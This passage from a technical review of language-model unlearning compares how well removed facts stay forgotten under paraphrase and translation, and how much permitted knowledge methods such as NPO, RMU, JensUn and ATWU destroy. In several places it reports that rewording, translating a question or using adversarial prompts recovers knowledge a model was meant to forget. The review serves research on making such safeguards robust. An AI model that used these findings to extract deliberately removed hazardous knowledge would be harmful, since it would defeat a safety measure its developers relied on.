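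They followed each model as unlearning grew stronger and tracked how much it still knew of the target facts and of the permitted ones. Their main score divides both quantities by their starting values, plots one against the other, and takes the area under the curve:

$$u=\frac{\text{target knowledge now}}{\text{target knowledge at the start}},\qquad r=\frac{\text{permitted knowledge now}}{\text{permitted knowledge at the start}},\qquad \text{Norm-AUC}=\int_0^1 r\,du$$

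A value of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and higher values mean it loses the target facts faster. A second score uses the same curve without dividing by the starting values.

Wu and colleagues report that learning from several paraphrases was at least as good in 44 of 48 comparisons when they tested with descriptions the model had not seen, and in 39 of 48 when they tested with the original training texts. The advantage is small, however, with an average gain in Norm-AUC of about 0.03 across the 24 settings in their table for unseen descriptions.

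The scoring explains part of the disagreement. On the family dataset, Llama 2 gave unseen descriptions an average score of 0.47 after learning from one description and 0.68 after learning from several. Suppose unlearning cuts the first score by 50% and the second by 60%, while permitted knowledge falls by 10% in both models. The model that learned from several descriptions does better on Norm-AUC because it loses a larger share of the target knowledge for the same damage. But it still scores 0.27 on the target facts, compared with 0.24 for the other model, so it does worse when measured by what remains after unlearning, as Xu and colleagues do.

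What each experiment removed probably matters more. Xu and colleagues unlearned one text and left 50 others with the same content in the training data. By the paper's definitions, those 50 belong to the data that the retain terms protect. Six of the eight methods had a retain term, so they may have retrained the model on the content they were meant to remove. This can't be the full explanation, because task vectors have no retain term and also did worse when similar texts were present. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the permitted facts were different from the targets, and nothing in the unlearning step reinforced the targets.

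Xu and colleagues' image experiments show the same thing more clearly. They retrained a classifier from scratch on data that excluded one picture of a handwritten digit but included five partly masked copies of it. A program that reconstructs training images from a model's weights still recovered something close to the removed picture. When they removed the copies too, the program mostly failed. On a similar set of clothing pictures, removing five copies along with the target lowered accuracy by only 0.5%.

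The two papers therefore don't conflict. Learning a fact from many texts doesn't seem to prevent its removal if the forget set represents the fact broadly and the retain set doesn't contain it. Xu and colleagues' best result is consistent with this, because the models in that experiment had also trained on all 51 versions. A developer removing hazardous knowledge should search the retain set for other descriptions of that knowledge, especially if both sets come from the same scientific literature.

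A retain set can also conflict with the forget set inside a single document. When Wu and colleagues taught models the family facts in short biographies that mixed targets with permitted facts, Norm-AUC mostly stayed close to 0.5. It rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when they chose targets that covered whole biographies, and by 0.09 to 0.14 when they kept the original targets but gave each fact its own sentence. Research papers rarely separate hazardous details from ordinary science this clearly, and developers usually can't control how the papers are written.

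## Does forgetting in one language carry over to others?

Nearly all the rewordings so far have been in English, but a translation changes more of the prompt. The Spanish question about Ainsley Veyra's employer keeps little besides her name and the year, and a Hindi or Chinese version would normally write the name in different characters too. An English paraphrase can replace most of the important words, but it keeps English grammar and common words such as "since", so the model probably processes it with many of the same parameters. If unlearning in English makes a model forget a fact in Hindi, the unlearning must have changed something the model uses for both languages.

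Researchers have long suspected that forgetting in one language often doesn't carry over to others. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) used Spanish and Russian prompts to test a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, because fine-tuning doesn't always transfer between languages. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) tested Spanish and French questions about real people, and these undid less of the unlearning than two kinds of deliberate attack. These were small side tests, and larger experiments followed in 2026.

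### Unlearning TOFU in one language at a time

*Multilingual Amnesia* (Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU from English into nine other languages and fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on all ten versions. The researchers then made the model unlearn two of TOFU's 200 invented authors in one language and measured the length-corrected probability of the correct answers in all ten. They used three unlearning methods, which were NPO, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain term), and gradient difference with an added KL term to keep the model's outputs on permitted text close to the original model's.

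The table shows what happened when they unlearned the English version. The averages in the last column come from their scores for each language.

| Model | Probability in English | Average in the other nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient difference with KL term | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Never trained on these two authors | 0.09 | 0.12 |

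Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting stays mostly within the language of the forget set. That fits their results for NPO, but gradient difference moved the other languages about halfway to the level of a model that had never seen the authors, which is better described as partial transfer. The methods also differ in how strongly they unlearn. NPO hadn't fully removed the forget set in English, which may be why it affected the other languages so little.

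A model can still give the correct answer after its probability falls. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the average probability in French was only 0.24. But when asked in French which award one of the authors had won, the model correctly named the Prix Goncourt, while in English it made up a prize. There are no leak rates for this experiment, so it's unclear how often this happened.

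It was also a hard test, because the model had learned every fact in ten languages and the forget set contained only one of the ten versions. Xu and colleagues had similar trouble removing one text while 50 rewordings of it remained in the training data. A fact learned only in English might be easier to remove, but the model may not have known it in other languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) varies the language in which the model learns the facts. After learning them in English, Gemma2-9B scored 97 on English questions, 86 on German, 47 on Russian and 12 on Chinese before any unlearning. A low Chinese score after unlearning would therefore be very little evidence that the model had forgotten the facts.

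Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues got a different result when they tried to remove national stereotypes. They trained the model on English multiple-choice questions to choose "Unknown" over a stereotyped answer, and it chose stereotyped answers much less often in all the other languages as well. The model had learned these stereotypes in its original training, rather than through separate training in each of ten languages, which may explain why the effect carried over. But it was also learning to pick "Unknown", and a new habit may carry over more easily than the loss of a fact. The results don't show which explanation is correct.

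### Subtracting a fact from the weights

If languages share part of a model's weights, an unlearning method could look for that part and remove it. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested their method UNLEARN, which does this in three steps:

1. Train one layer at a time on the text to forget, with the other layers frozen. A narrow bottleneck forces the result, a matrix T, to use only a few directions.
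2. Do the same for related tasks that the model should keep, and remove from T whatever lies along their directions.
3. Subtract the result from the layer's weights.

With t for a direction in T and o₁, o₂ and so on for the directions of the permitted tasks, the second step is

$$t'=t-\sum_j\frac{t\cdot o_j}{o_j\cdot o_j}\,o_j$$

If t is (3, 4) and the only permitted direction is (1, 0), t′ is (0, 4). With T′ for the matrix built from these cleaned directions, and α between 0 and 1, the new weights are

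$$W'=W-\alpha T'-(1-\alpha)T$$

A larger α protects related knowledge better but may remove less of the target.

Lizzo and Heck tested unlearning in seven models, using TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, plus Hindi and Chinese versions written in Latin letters. The forget set covered 20 authors, and they counted unlearning as successful if TOFU's forget quality, a p-value, was above 0.1. Of the seven methods they compared, only UNLEARN passed when the forget set and the questions were in different languages. On Llama 3, NPO scored 0.03 in English and less than 10⁻¹³ in Spanish. Most of the other methods had already failed in English, so their failure in Spanish is only weak evidence about whether forgetting carries over.

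Lizzo and Heck's October 2026 paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, repeats their results for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23 to argue against judging privacy by a single benchmark, so it is not a second experiment. It does add a check of the translations, in which bilingual reviewers read 400 examples per version and accepted 93% to 99% of them.

The table combines the main pairs from both experiments. "Probability left" is the percentage of the original answer probability that remained in Aya-Expanse after unlearning with gradient difference. The last three columns give forget quality for UNLEARN. In each cell, the number before the slash is for unlearning in the first language and testing in the second, and the number after it is for the reverse.

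| Languages | Same family? | Same script? | Probability left (%) | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French | Yes | Yes | 25 / 33 | – | – | – |
| English, Spanish | Yes | Yes | – | 0.197 / 0.182 | 0.177 / 0.162 | 0.248 / 0.192 |
| English, Italian | Yes | Yes | – | 0.249 / 0.216 | 0.201 / 0.152 | 0.263 / 0.229 |
| English, Indonesian | No | Yes | 29 / 35 | – | – | – |
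| English, Korean | No | No | 32 / 30 | – | – | – |
| English, Russian | Yes | No | 50 / 46 | – | – | – |
| English, Hindi | Yes | No | 88 / 80 | 0.040 / 0.002 | – | 0.040 / 0.008 |
| English, Hindi in Latin letters | Yes | Yes | – | 0.174 / 0.112 | – | 0.149 / 0.134 |
| English, Chinese | No | No | – | – | <0.001 / <0.001 | 0.046 / <0.001 |
| English, Chinese in Latin letters | No | Yes | – | – | <0.001 / 0.007 | 0.153 / 0.086 |
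| Farsi, Arabic | No | Yes | 45 / 58 | – | – | – |
| Hebrew, Arabic | Yes | No | 57 / 70 | – | – | – |
| Japanese, Korean | No | No | 31 / 37 | – | – | – |

The pass mark exaggerates some of these contrasts. With 400 questions, a forget quality of 0.040 means that the truth-ratio curves of the unlearned and retrained models are about 0.10 apart at their widest point. Before unlearning, Aya 23's gap in Hindi was about 0.34, so unlearning in English closed most of the gap in Hindi too, even though the result missed the pass mark. But the model's utility fell by about a third in Hindi, from 0.39 to 0.26, compared with 8% in English, so some of the apparent forgetting in Hindi may be damage to the model's general ability in that language.

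Several of the January figures also need checking. When Lizzo and Heck moved from Mixtral to the newer Magistral, forget quality rose by exactly 0.010 in all nine combinations of English, Spanish and Italian, which is very unlikely for real measurements. In the three tests that involve Spanish, the scores for gradient difference on Mixtral and Aya 23 are nearly identical, though the models are unrelated. The paper also gives two values, 0.241 and 0.177, for the same English-to-Spanish test on Mixtral. An independent replication would be more useful than another table from the same data.

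### Why some languages share more than others

Shared ancestry doesn't explain much of the transfer between languages. Unlearning in English caused less forgetting in Hindi and Russian, which are related to English, than in Indonesian and Korean, which are not. Arabic belongs to the same family as Hebrew but shares a script with Farsi, and forgetting transferred somewhat more between Arabic and Farsi than between Arabic and Hebrew, in both directions.

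Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues looked at three finer measures of the distance between two languages, based on their sentence structure, the way their sounds work, and their inventory of sounds. Sentence structure predicted transfer best, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the unlearning method, which accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation. The p-values of 0.001 or less are weaker evidence than they appear, because their calculation assumes that the 90 ordered pairs are independent, although each language appears in 18 of them. Distance also can't explain why forgetting transfers more in one direction than the other, because the distance between two languages is the same in both directions.

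Lizzo and Heck's versions in Latin letters are the best attempt to isolate the effect of script, because they keep the language and the facts the same. On Llama 3, unlearning in English gave a forget quality of 0.174 for Hindi in Latin letters and 0.040 for Hindi in its own script. Bad translation is unlikely to explain the gap, since reviewers accepted 94% of the Latin-letter translations and 97% of those in Hindi script. But changing the script also changes how the author's name is written, and in Latin letters it probably looks much as it does in English. PERMU's results suggested that unlearning can become tied to a name, and the same thing may be happening here. Names can't be the full explanation, given how well forgetting transferred between English and Korean. On Llama 4, the two versions of Hindi had nearly equal scores (0.095 and 0.085), so the effect of script may also depend on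 the model.

The effect of the amount of training data is harder to judge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* attributes why forgetting carries over better in one direction than the other to how much of each language the model saw in its original training. Lizzo and Heck found that forgetting usually carries over better from English than to it, and they give much the same explanation. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues emphasize examples of the opposite, in which unlearning in Indonesian affected English but not the other way round.

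Their full results don't support a general rule. With gradient difference, unlearning in English left 55% of the probability in the other languages on average, and unlearning in the others left 55% in English. With the KL term added, transfer towards English was stronger than transfer from it (33% left, against 46%), while with NPO it was very slightly weaker (88% against 85%). The differences between directions therefore depend partly on the unlearning method. None of these experiments varies the amount of training data while keeping the language fixed, for example by training otherwise identical models on more and less Hindi.

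Shared subspaces are one explanation of how forgetting crosses between languages, whereas script, grammar and training data might determine how much two languages share. Lizzo and Heck tested this explanation by using UNLEARN to split the weights for a fact into a part common to all the languages and a remainder for each one. Removing the common part made the model forget the fact in every language, while its utility stayed good. Removing one language's remainder affected almost only that language.

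This result is the strongest evidence that the languages share something that can be removed. It also fits a simple picture in which the model stores the fact once and needs language-specific weights to retrieve it, so losing either blocks the answer. In that picture, unlearning that disables only the English weights would leave the fact available in Spanish. But finding the shared part required the facts in all the languages, so the experiment doesn't show that an English forget set is enough to locate it.

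### Few leaks, but no baseline

A comparison from August 2026 seems to point the other way. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn two TOFU authors with NPO, SimNPO, RMU or AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers). They translated the 40 questions about these authors into seven languages, and 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) passed their threshold for a leak. The leak rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Adversarial prompts in English, which they scored differently, succeeded 73% to 84% of the time.

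This isn't good evidence that forgetting transferred. Gupta and colleagues give no scores in these languages from before unlearning, and a small model that learned the facts in English may never have been able to state them in Hindi. They also scored leaks by word overlap. If the reference answers were in English, a correct answer in Arabic would share almost no words with them and would count as forgotten. In each of the seven languages, NPO, AltPO and RMU had exactly the same leak rate, which is odd for three such different methods. Perhaps a few answers pass the threshold for a leak whether or not the model has forgotten anything.

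*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested hazardous knowledge by rewording WMDP's biology questions in several ways, including translation. It found that robustness to rewording depended on the unlearning method.

### What smoothing would predict

Lipschitz regularisation and VAT don't appear to have been applied to language-model unlearning, so the closest evidence on translation is the Harry Potter test of latent adversarial training, which did somewhat better in Spanish than unlearning without it. Sheshadri and colleagues aimed the perturbations at the original text of the books, so the gain in Spanish didn't require Spanish training text. But the test left little room for improvement, and many of the characters' names are the same in Spanish. The effect of smoothing in a harder language has to be inferred from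 theory.

Smoothing at the embeddings should add little to whatever transfer between languages the forget loss achieves by itself. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the Spanish question about Veyra has ten tokens, like the English one, and differs from it in eight positions. It is therefore √8 × D, or 2.8D, away, where D is the distance between any two different tokens. A Hindi question of the same length that shared only the year would be at least 3D away. The same English question about a colleague is only 1.4D away, so a perturbation radius small enough to exclude it would also exclude both translations.

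A middle layer offers more hope. Suppose that the hidden state there is the sum of a part m for the meaning and a part g for the language:

$$h(x)=m(x)+g_{\text{language}}$$

The distance between the English question and its translation is then the length of the difference between their language parts. If that length is 4 for Spanish and the nearest permitted question is at distance 6, the ratio of the two distances, κ, is 0.67, and a radius of 5 covers the translation without reaching the permitted question. If the length is 9 for Hindi, κ is 1.5, and any radius that covers the translation also covers the permitted question. Smoothing at this layer should help in languages where κ is below 1, whatever their family or script.

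The kind of perturbation should matter too. In 4,096 dimensions, random noise of length 4 typically moves the hidden state only 4/64, or about 0.06, along the direction from English to Spanish. A search for the worst perturbation would find that direction if moving along it brings the answer back. A developer could skip the search, and avoid translating any hazardous text, by averaging the difference between Spanish and English hidden states over harmless sentences and then training the model to forget at the original hidden state plus that average. This is only a deduction from the formula, and it fails if the shift between languages varies with the subject.

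An experiment to test these predictions could start by teaching a model invented facts in English only. Before unlearning, the tester would ask about the facts in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean and Hindi, keep those the model can give in each language, and measure κ at several layers. Five models would then unlearn from an English-only forget set, one with NPO alone and four with NPO plus either random or worst-case perturbations, applied at either the embeddings or a middle layer. A sixth model's forget set would include translations, to show what direct coverage achieves. All six should forget equally well in English and keep similar amounts of permitted knowledge, because stronger unlearning alone can look like better transfer.

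Both predictions hold if smoothing at the embeddings does no better than NPO outside English and worst-case smoothing at the middle layer helps most where κ is lowest. Also running the Korean and Hindi questions with the names in Latin letters would show how much of the transfer depends on the name.

### The cost of a multilingual forget set

The direct alternative is to translate the forget set, which multiplies its size by the number of languages and the number of wordings. Four hundred questions in five wordings and ten languages make 20,000 entries, and processing each once takes 50 times as much computation as processing the original set. For hazardous knowledge, a reviewer also has to know both the language and the science to check each translation.

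A developer may not need to unlearn in every language. Lizzo and Heck put every language version except one into the forget set and tested on the one left out. On Llama 4, forget quality in Spanish was 0.423 after this joint unlearning, compared with 0.218 after unlearning in the best other single language and 0.493 after unlearning in Spanish itself. In Hindi the corresponding figures were 0.123, 0.085 and 0.188. Lizzo and Heck report an improvement for every language they left out, but in their table, Spanish on Aya 23 scored 0.165 after joint unlearning and 0.248 after unlearning in English alone.

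Adding languages to the unlearning didn't seem to reduce utility further. Llama 4's utility in Hindi fell from 0.47 to 0.41 after joint unlearning and to 0.37 after unlearning in English alone. Perhaps the versions in other languages help UNLEARN separate the facts from the languages that express them.

However, unlearning in some languages may harm a model's handling of ordinary text more than unlearning in others. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Averaged over ten languages, it rose by 0.55 after unlearning in English, 1.25 after Hindi and 1.44 after Farsi. When Lizzo and Heck left out Hindi, the forget set still contained the same Hindi sentences in Latin letters, so their result provides little evidence about a language that is missing from the forget set altogether.

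## What wider forgetting costs in permitted knowledge

Perplexity on ordinary text measures the general damage from unlearning. Over-forgetting, the unintended loss of permitted knowledge, can be much more local, because the permitted questions most at risk are those that resemble the removed ones.

### A hazardous topic and the textbook question beside it

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how to make a respiratory virus spread more easily between people. The model should still tell a biology student how influenza passes from one person to another, which is explained in any school textbook. But the student's question shares much of its vocabulary with the hazardous ones, and the model probably draws on some of the same knowledge to answer both.

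A larger perturbation radius covers more rewordings of the hazardous questions and eventually the student's question too. The table uses invented figures for 100 hazardous rewordings and 100 textbook questions.

| Perturbation radius | Hazardous rewordings covered | Textbook questions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 |
| 6 | 90 | 35 |

Increasing the radius from 2 to 4 covers 30 more rewordings and loses nine textbook questions. Increasing it from 4 to 6 covers only 20 more rewordings and loses another 25 questions.

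A broader forget set can do the same damage. Averaging over many wordings concentrates the forgetting on what those wordings have in common. Questions about making a virus more transmissible share general ideas about infection that the student needs.

The usual way to protect permitted knowledge is to put textbook questions in the retain set, but smoothing limits how well this can work. Suppose the model should begin a refusal with probability 0.90 for a hazardous question and 0.01 for a student's textbook question. If the local Lipschitz constant is 0.5, the two questions have to be at least 0.89/0.5, or about 1.8, apart. If they are closer, the model can't be that smooth and still produce both probabilities.

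### One word from the forget set in a harmless question

An unlearned model can get a harmless question wrong because an ordinary user happened to include a single word from the forget set. A model that has unlearned Veyra's employer, for instance, might get this sum wrong: "Ainsley Veyra has 12 apples and gives away five. How many are left?" *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* finds this weakness both in RMU and its variants and in methods such as NPO. The paper compares it to a backdoor, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears, except that here the unlearning creates the trigger. After RMU, for example, words from the forget set can displace the hidden states of any other sentence they appear in.

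The paper's analysis treats the stray word as random noise of variance η in the hidden state. With J for the derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden state, the change in the output is approximately

$$\Delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta\,J^{\top}J)$$

Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 0.4, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gradient of this lead has length 5. The lead then varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model answers wrongly about 21% of the time. If training reduces the gradient's length to 2, the error rate falls to about 2%.

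Random noise augmentation (RNA), the paper's remedy, adds a little Gaussian noise to the hidden states of retain-set text during unlearning, while the retain loss still asks for the original behaviour. For noise ξ of variance μ and a loss ℓ at the hidden state z,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z+\xi)\big]\approx\ell(z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\ell(z)\big)$$

The paper uses this expansion to explain why noise makes a model forget. The same expansion, applied to the retain loss, shows that RNA also penalises curvature around permitted questions, so it is a form of local smoothing. Here the smoothing protects permitted knowledge instead of extending the forgetting. It helps the model give the right answer to the sum throughout a small region, so that Veyra's name doesn't move the model outside that region.

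According to the paper, RNA makes unlearned models significantly more robust to stray words and preserves both forgetting and general performance. But the noise model is a rough fit for RMU, because RMU draws its random vector once. Every word from the forget set should therefore push hidden states towards the same place, while random noise has only a small component in any one direction. Adding noise along the direction of that vector might work better. Smoothing on the retain side could also work against smoothing on the forget side, because RNA would help the model answer a reworded hazardous question that lies very close to a permitted one.

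### How JensUn and ATWU balance forgetting and retention

JensUn, the method that trains a model to reply "No idea", tries to limit the damage through its choice of loss. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities P and Q with their average M:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

On the forget set, P is the model's output and Q is the refusal. On the retain set, Q is the original model's output. Singh and colleagues calculate how hard the forget loss pushes on the model's token scores when the refusal token has probability q. The push is 2(1 − q) with ordinary KL divergence and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) with JSD. At q = 0.001, it is about 2.0 with KL divergence and 0.007 with JSD.

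The difference between KL divergence and JSD as forget losses matters most at the start of training. The retain loss compares the model with the original, so it has no effect until the model has changed. KL divergence produces its largest gradients at that point, and in the JensUn experiments the model never recovered from the early damage. JSD's gradients start small, so those of the forget and retain losses grow together. On LPF, a set of questions about historical events, the KL version leaked 1% of the facts and kept retained accuracy at 51.3%, while JensUn leaked none and kept it at 56.0%.

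ATWU limits the damage by choosing which tokens to forget. In "Ainsley Veyra has worked for Lunaris Prism since 2019", the company's name has to go, but the model needs "has worked for" in countless other sentences. ATWU gives each forget-set token i a weight between 0 and 1, computed from its hidden state hᵢ:

$$L=L_{retain}+\sum_i z_i\,\ell_{forget,i},\qquad z_i=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h_i)$$

Training alternates between updating the token weights w and updating the model. If forgetting a token raises the retain loss, that token's weight tends to fall. A separate penalty keeps the weights from all going to zero.

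The table shows worst-case leak rates over paraphrases, average accuracy on retained questions, and win rates against the original model in everyday conversation, all in per cent. The LPF results are from Singh and colleagues, who also trained every method on five paraphrases of each question. The TOFU results are from Yüce and colleagues, for an 8-billion-parameter model that unlearned a tenth of the invented authors.

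| Method | LPF: leaked | LPF: retained | LPF: win rate | TOFU: leaked | TOFU: retained | TOFU: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.0 | 60.1 | 50 | 99.5 | 67.8 | 50 |
| Gradient difference | 2.0 | 46.8 | 22 | 60.0 | 56.1 | 48 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 27 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 49 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 10 | 30.5 | 63.4 | 51 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 37 | 12.8 | 66.9 | 51 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 48 | 2.0 | 61.3 | 11 |
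| ATWU | – | – | – | 4.8 | 65.4 | 58 |

JensUn has the lowest leak rate in both experiments. Its win rate is nearly normal on LPF but very poor on TOFU. ATWU leaks slightly more on TOFU but does much less harm. RMU also does well on TOFU, which Yüce and colleagues attribute to careful tuning, especially of the layer it acts on.

The loss function matters as well as the choice of tokens. On a 1-billion-parameter model, Yüce and colleagues used labels that marked exactly which tokens carried each fact. Gradient ascent on those tokens reduced the worst-case leak rate by only 47%. A loss function that weakens its updates as a token's probability falls reduced it by 90%, with a 4% drop in retained answers. ATWU, which used no labels, reduced the leak rate by 84%, with a 6% drop in retained answers.

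Forgetting real people removes more permitted knowledge. On RWKU, ATWU cut the leak rate from 84.8% to 15.8%, but retained accuracy fell from 65.8% to 50.9%, so the model lost nearly a quarter of the permitted answers it had previously gotten right. JensUn had a lower leak rate, 12.4%, but its retained accuracy was only 42.0%. Singh and colleagues saw a similar loss with JensUn on RWKU, which they attribute to the test's retained questions being entirely different from the retain set used in training. That is a bad sign for unlearning hazardous knowledge, since no retain set can cover all the permitted science around it. When Singh and colleagues raised the number of people to forget from 10 to 20, retention held up, but the leak rate on direct questions rose from 6.1% to 16.9%.

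### A zero leak rate with almost no retained answers

In one run, Yüce and colleagues used JensUn to make a 1-billion-parameter model unlearn 5% of TOFU's invented authors. The worst-case leak rate was zero, meaning that no paraphrase recovered any of the unlearned facts. But accuracy on the retained authors fell from 42.9% to 1.1%. The model didn't leak because it could answer almost no questions about any of the invented authors. Its MMLU score was still 45.4%, slightly higher than before unlearning.

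The most likely explanation is that the refusal spread. TOFU's questions are similar, and a model that answers "No idea" to every question about an author would get these scores, although a model that produces gibberish would too. The settings probably contributed. Yüce and colleagues chose them once per model and reused them for all three sizes of forget set, and JensUn had the highest learning rate of any method on this model. With the same settings and a tenth of the authors to forget, JensUn leaked 1.8% and retained accuracy was 36.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model, with a lower learning rate, leaked 1.0% after forgetting 5% of the authors, and its retained accuracy was 61.2%. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may also have contributed to the collapse.

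JensUn's own paper reports a better balance, partly because Singh and colleagues tuned the method on LPF for the best compromise between forgetting and usefulness. Yüce and colleagues tuned it on TOFU for extraction strength, which doesn't measure conversation. LPF also covers real events that the model learned about in its original training, whereas TOFU covers fictional authors that the model learned about in one fine-tuning run, from text in one style.

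Singh and colleagues checked whether refusals spread, and found refusals or broken answers in only 4.2% of 4,000 replies to related questions. The number of replies matches their 400 retain-set training questions in ten wordings each, so the test probably used the same facts as JensUn's training, which would make it easier than a test on new facts.

Average accuracy can also hide where the damage is. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) sorts retained questions into groups by meaning. After a model unlearned the Challenger disaster with JensUn, its overall accuracy on retained questions fell only from 51.1% to 46.9%, but it fell from 44% to 16% in one group and from 64.8% to 61.6% in another. Every score in the most damaged group is a multiple of 4%, so that group may contain only 25 questions. An improved version, JensUn++, scored 32% in that group and had a 0% leak rate, compared with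 24% for JensUn.

### RMU and the paraphrased face questions

A paraphrase can also make a method look better than it is. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a model that processes both images and text. It had to forget the names of three celebrities and still recognise seven others. The forgetting score is 100% minus the accuracy on the three, and the retention score is the accuracy on the seven, so higher is better for both. On paraphrased questions, RMU's forgetting score rose from 54% to 98%, which looks like excellent robustness to rewording, but its retention score fell from 41% to 4%.

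The table converts the forgetting scores back into accuracy. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers about removed people and then about permitted people, so the first number should be low and the second high. The clues were short descriptions that didn't identify anyone, such as that the person was a veteran football coach.

| Model | Original question | Paraphrase | Yes-or-no question | Question with a clue |
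|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77 / 81 | 83 / 81 | 98 / 99 | 90 / 95 |
| NPO | 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| RMU | 46 / 41 | 2 / 4 | 77 / 94 | 79 / 80 |
| HFRU | 0 / 99 | 0 / 100 | 4 / 99 | 0 / 100 |

After RMU, the model failed on nearly every paraphrased question, both for the people it was meant to forget and for those it was meant to keep. With a clue, it named about 80% of the people in both groups, so it could still recognise those it was meant to forget. The failures came mostly from the new wording, which disrupted the model's ability to give names, rather than from forgetting. The average score on four general vision-language tests fell only from 59.9% to 59.4%, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

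HFRU, which retrains only the part of the model that processes images, avoided the trade-off almost completely. Lin and colleagues developed the method, so an independent test would be useful. Removing three faces while keeping seven others is also much easier than removing a hazardous procedure while keeping the biology around it.

### Where forgetting should stop across languages

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether forgetting carries over to other languages and whether it leaves related facts intact. It pairs each fact to forget with a similar fact the model should keep. For example, a model might have to forget the damage from Hurricane Helene but remember the damage from Hurricane Milton, which struck in the same season. The benchmark has 800 such pairs in ten languages, and each fact has one main question and three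 rewordings.

Shao and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B all the facts in all ten languages. They then ran each unlearning method in one language at a time, with the forget and retain sets both in that language. In the main setting, the removed facts should disappear from every language. The table gives the average ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Model | Removed facts, same language | Removed facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, same language | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
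|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the removed facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

On average, these methods removed too much. Average scores for the removed facts fell below 0.21, the level of a model that never learned them, both in the language of the forget set and in other languages. Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting is incomplete in the other languages because scores there are higher than in the language of the forget set. That was true of some language pairs. After gradient difference in Bengali, for example, the score for removed facts in English was still 0.52.

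The clearest result is that NPO and SimNPO preserved neighbouring facts in the language of the retain set, but scores on those facts fell by nearly half in the other languages. In the benchmark's second setting, after unlearning with NPO in Arabic, neighbouring facts scored 0.60 in Arabic and an average of 0.03 in the other languages. A developer who unlearns in English and checks permitted knowledge only in English would miss this loss.

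In that second setting, forgetting should stay within one language, but even the best of the six methods cut the average score for the removed facts in other languages from 0.81 to 0.18. Shao and colleagues present this setting as a stress test of control; nobody would want hazardous knowledge to survive in nine languages out of ten. The general score was again misleading. After gradient ascent, the model still scored 78.7% on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, compared with 80.9% before unlearning, but its score for neighbouring facts in the language of the forget set had fallen from 0.83 to 0.08.

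Rewording the questions affected scores for permitted facts more than for removed ones. Rewording the main questions changed scores for removed facts by at most 3.7 percentage points, but changed scores for neighbouring permitted facts by up to 20.7 points in the language of the retain set. A test that rewords only the questions about removed facts would therefore overestimate how much permitted knowledge is still accessible.

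### Two numbers to ask for

Anyone assessing a claim of robust unlearning should ask for the worst-case leak rate on rewordings of the removed content and the accuracy on permitted content reworded in the same way. The permitted questions should be closely related to the removed ones but absent from the retain set. Both sets should use the same question forms, languages and number of wordings, and both results should be reported alongside the original model's.

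A single score that combines leakage with retained permitted knowledge hides the trade-off between them, and the right balance depends on the use. On RWKU, JensUn and WGA, a method that weights tokens by the model's confidence in them, have similar unlearning quality scores of 49.3 and 51.9. JensUn leaks 12.4% and keeps 42.0% of permitted answers, while WGA leaks 18.7% and keeps 48.6%. For a dangerous procedure, the lower leak rate may be worth the loss of permitted answers. A company that runs a biology tutor would also need to know whether the model can still explain how influenza spreads, however a student words the question.
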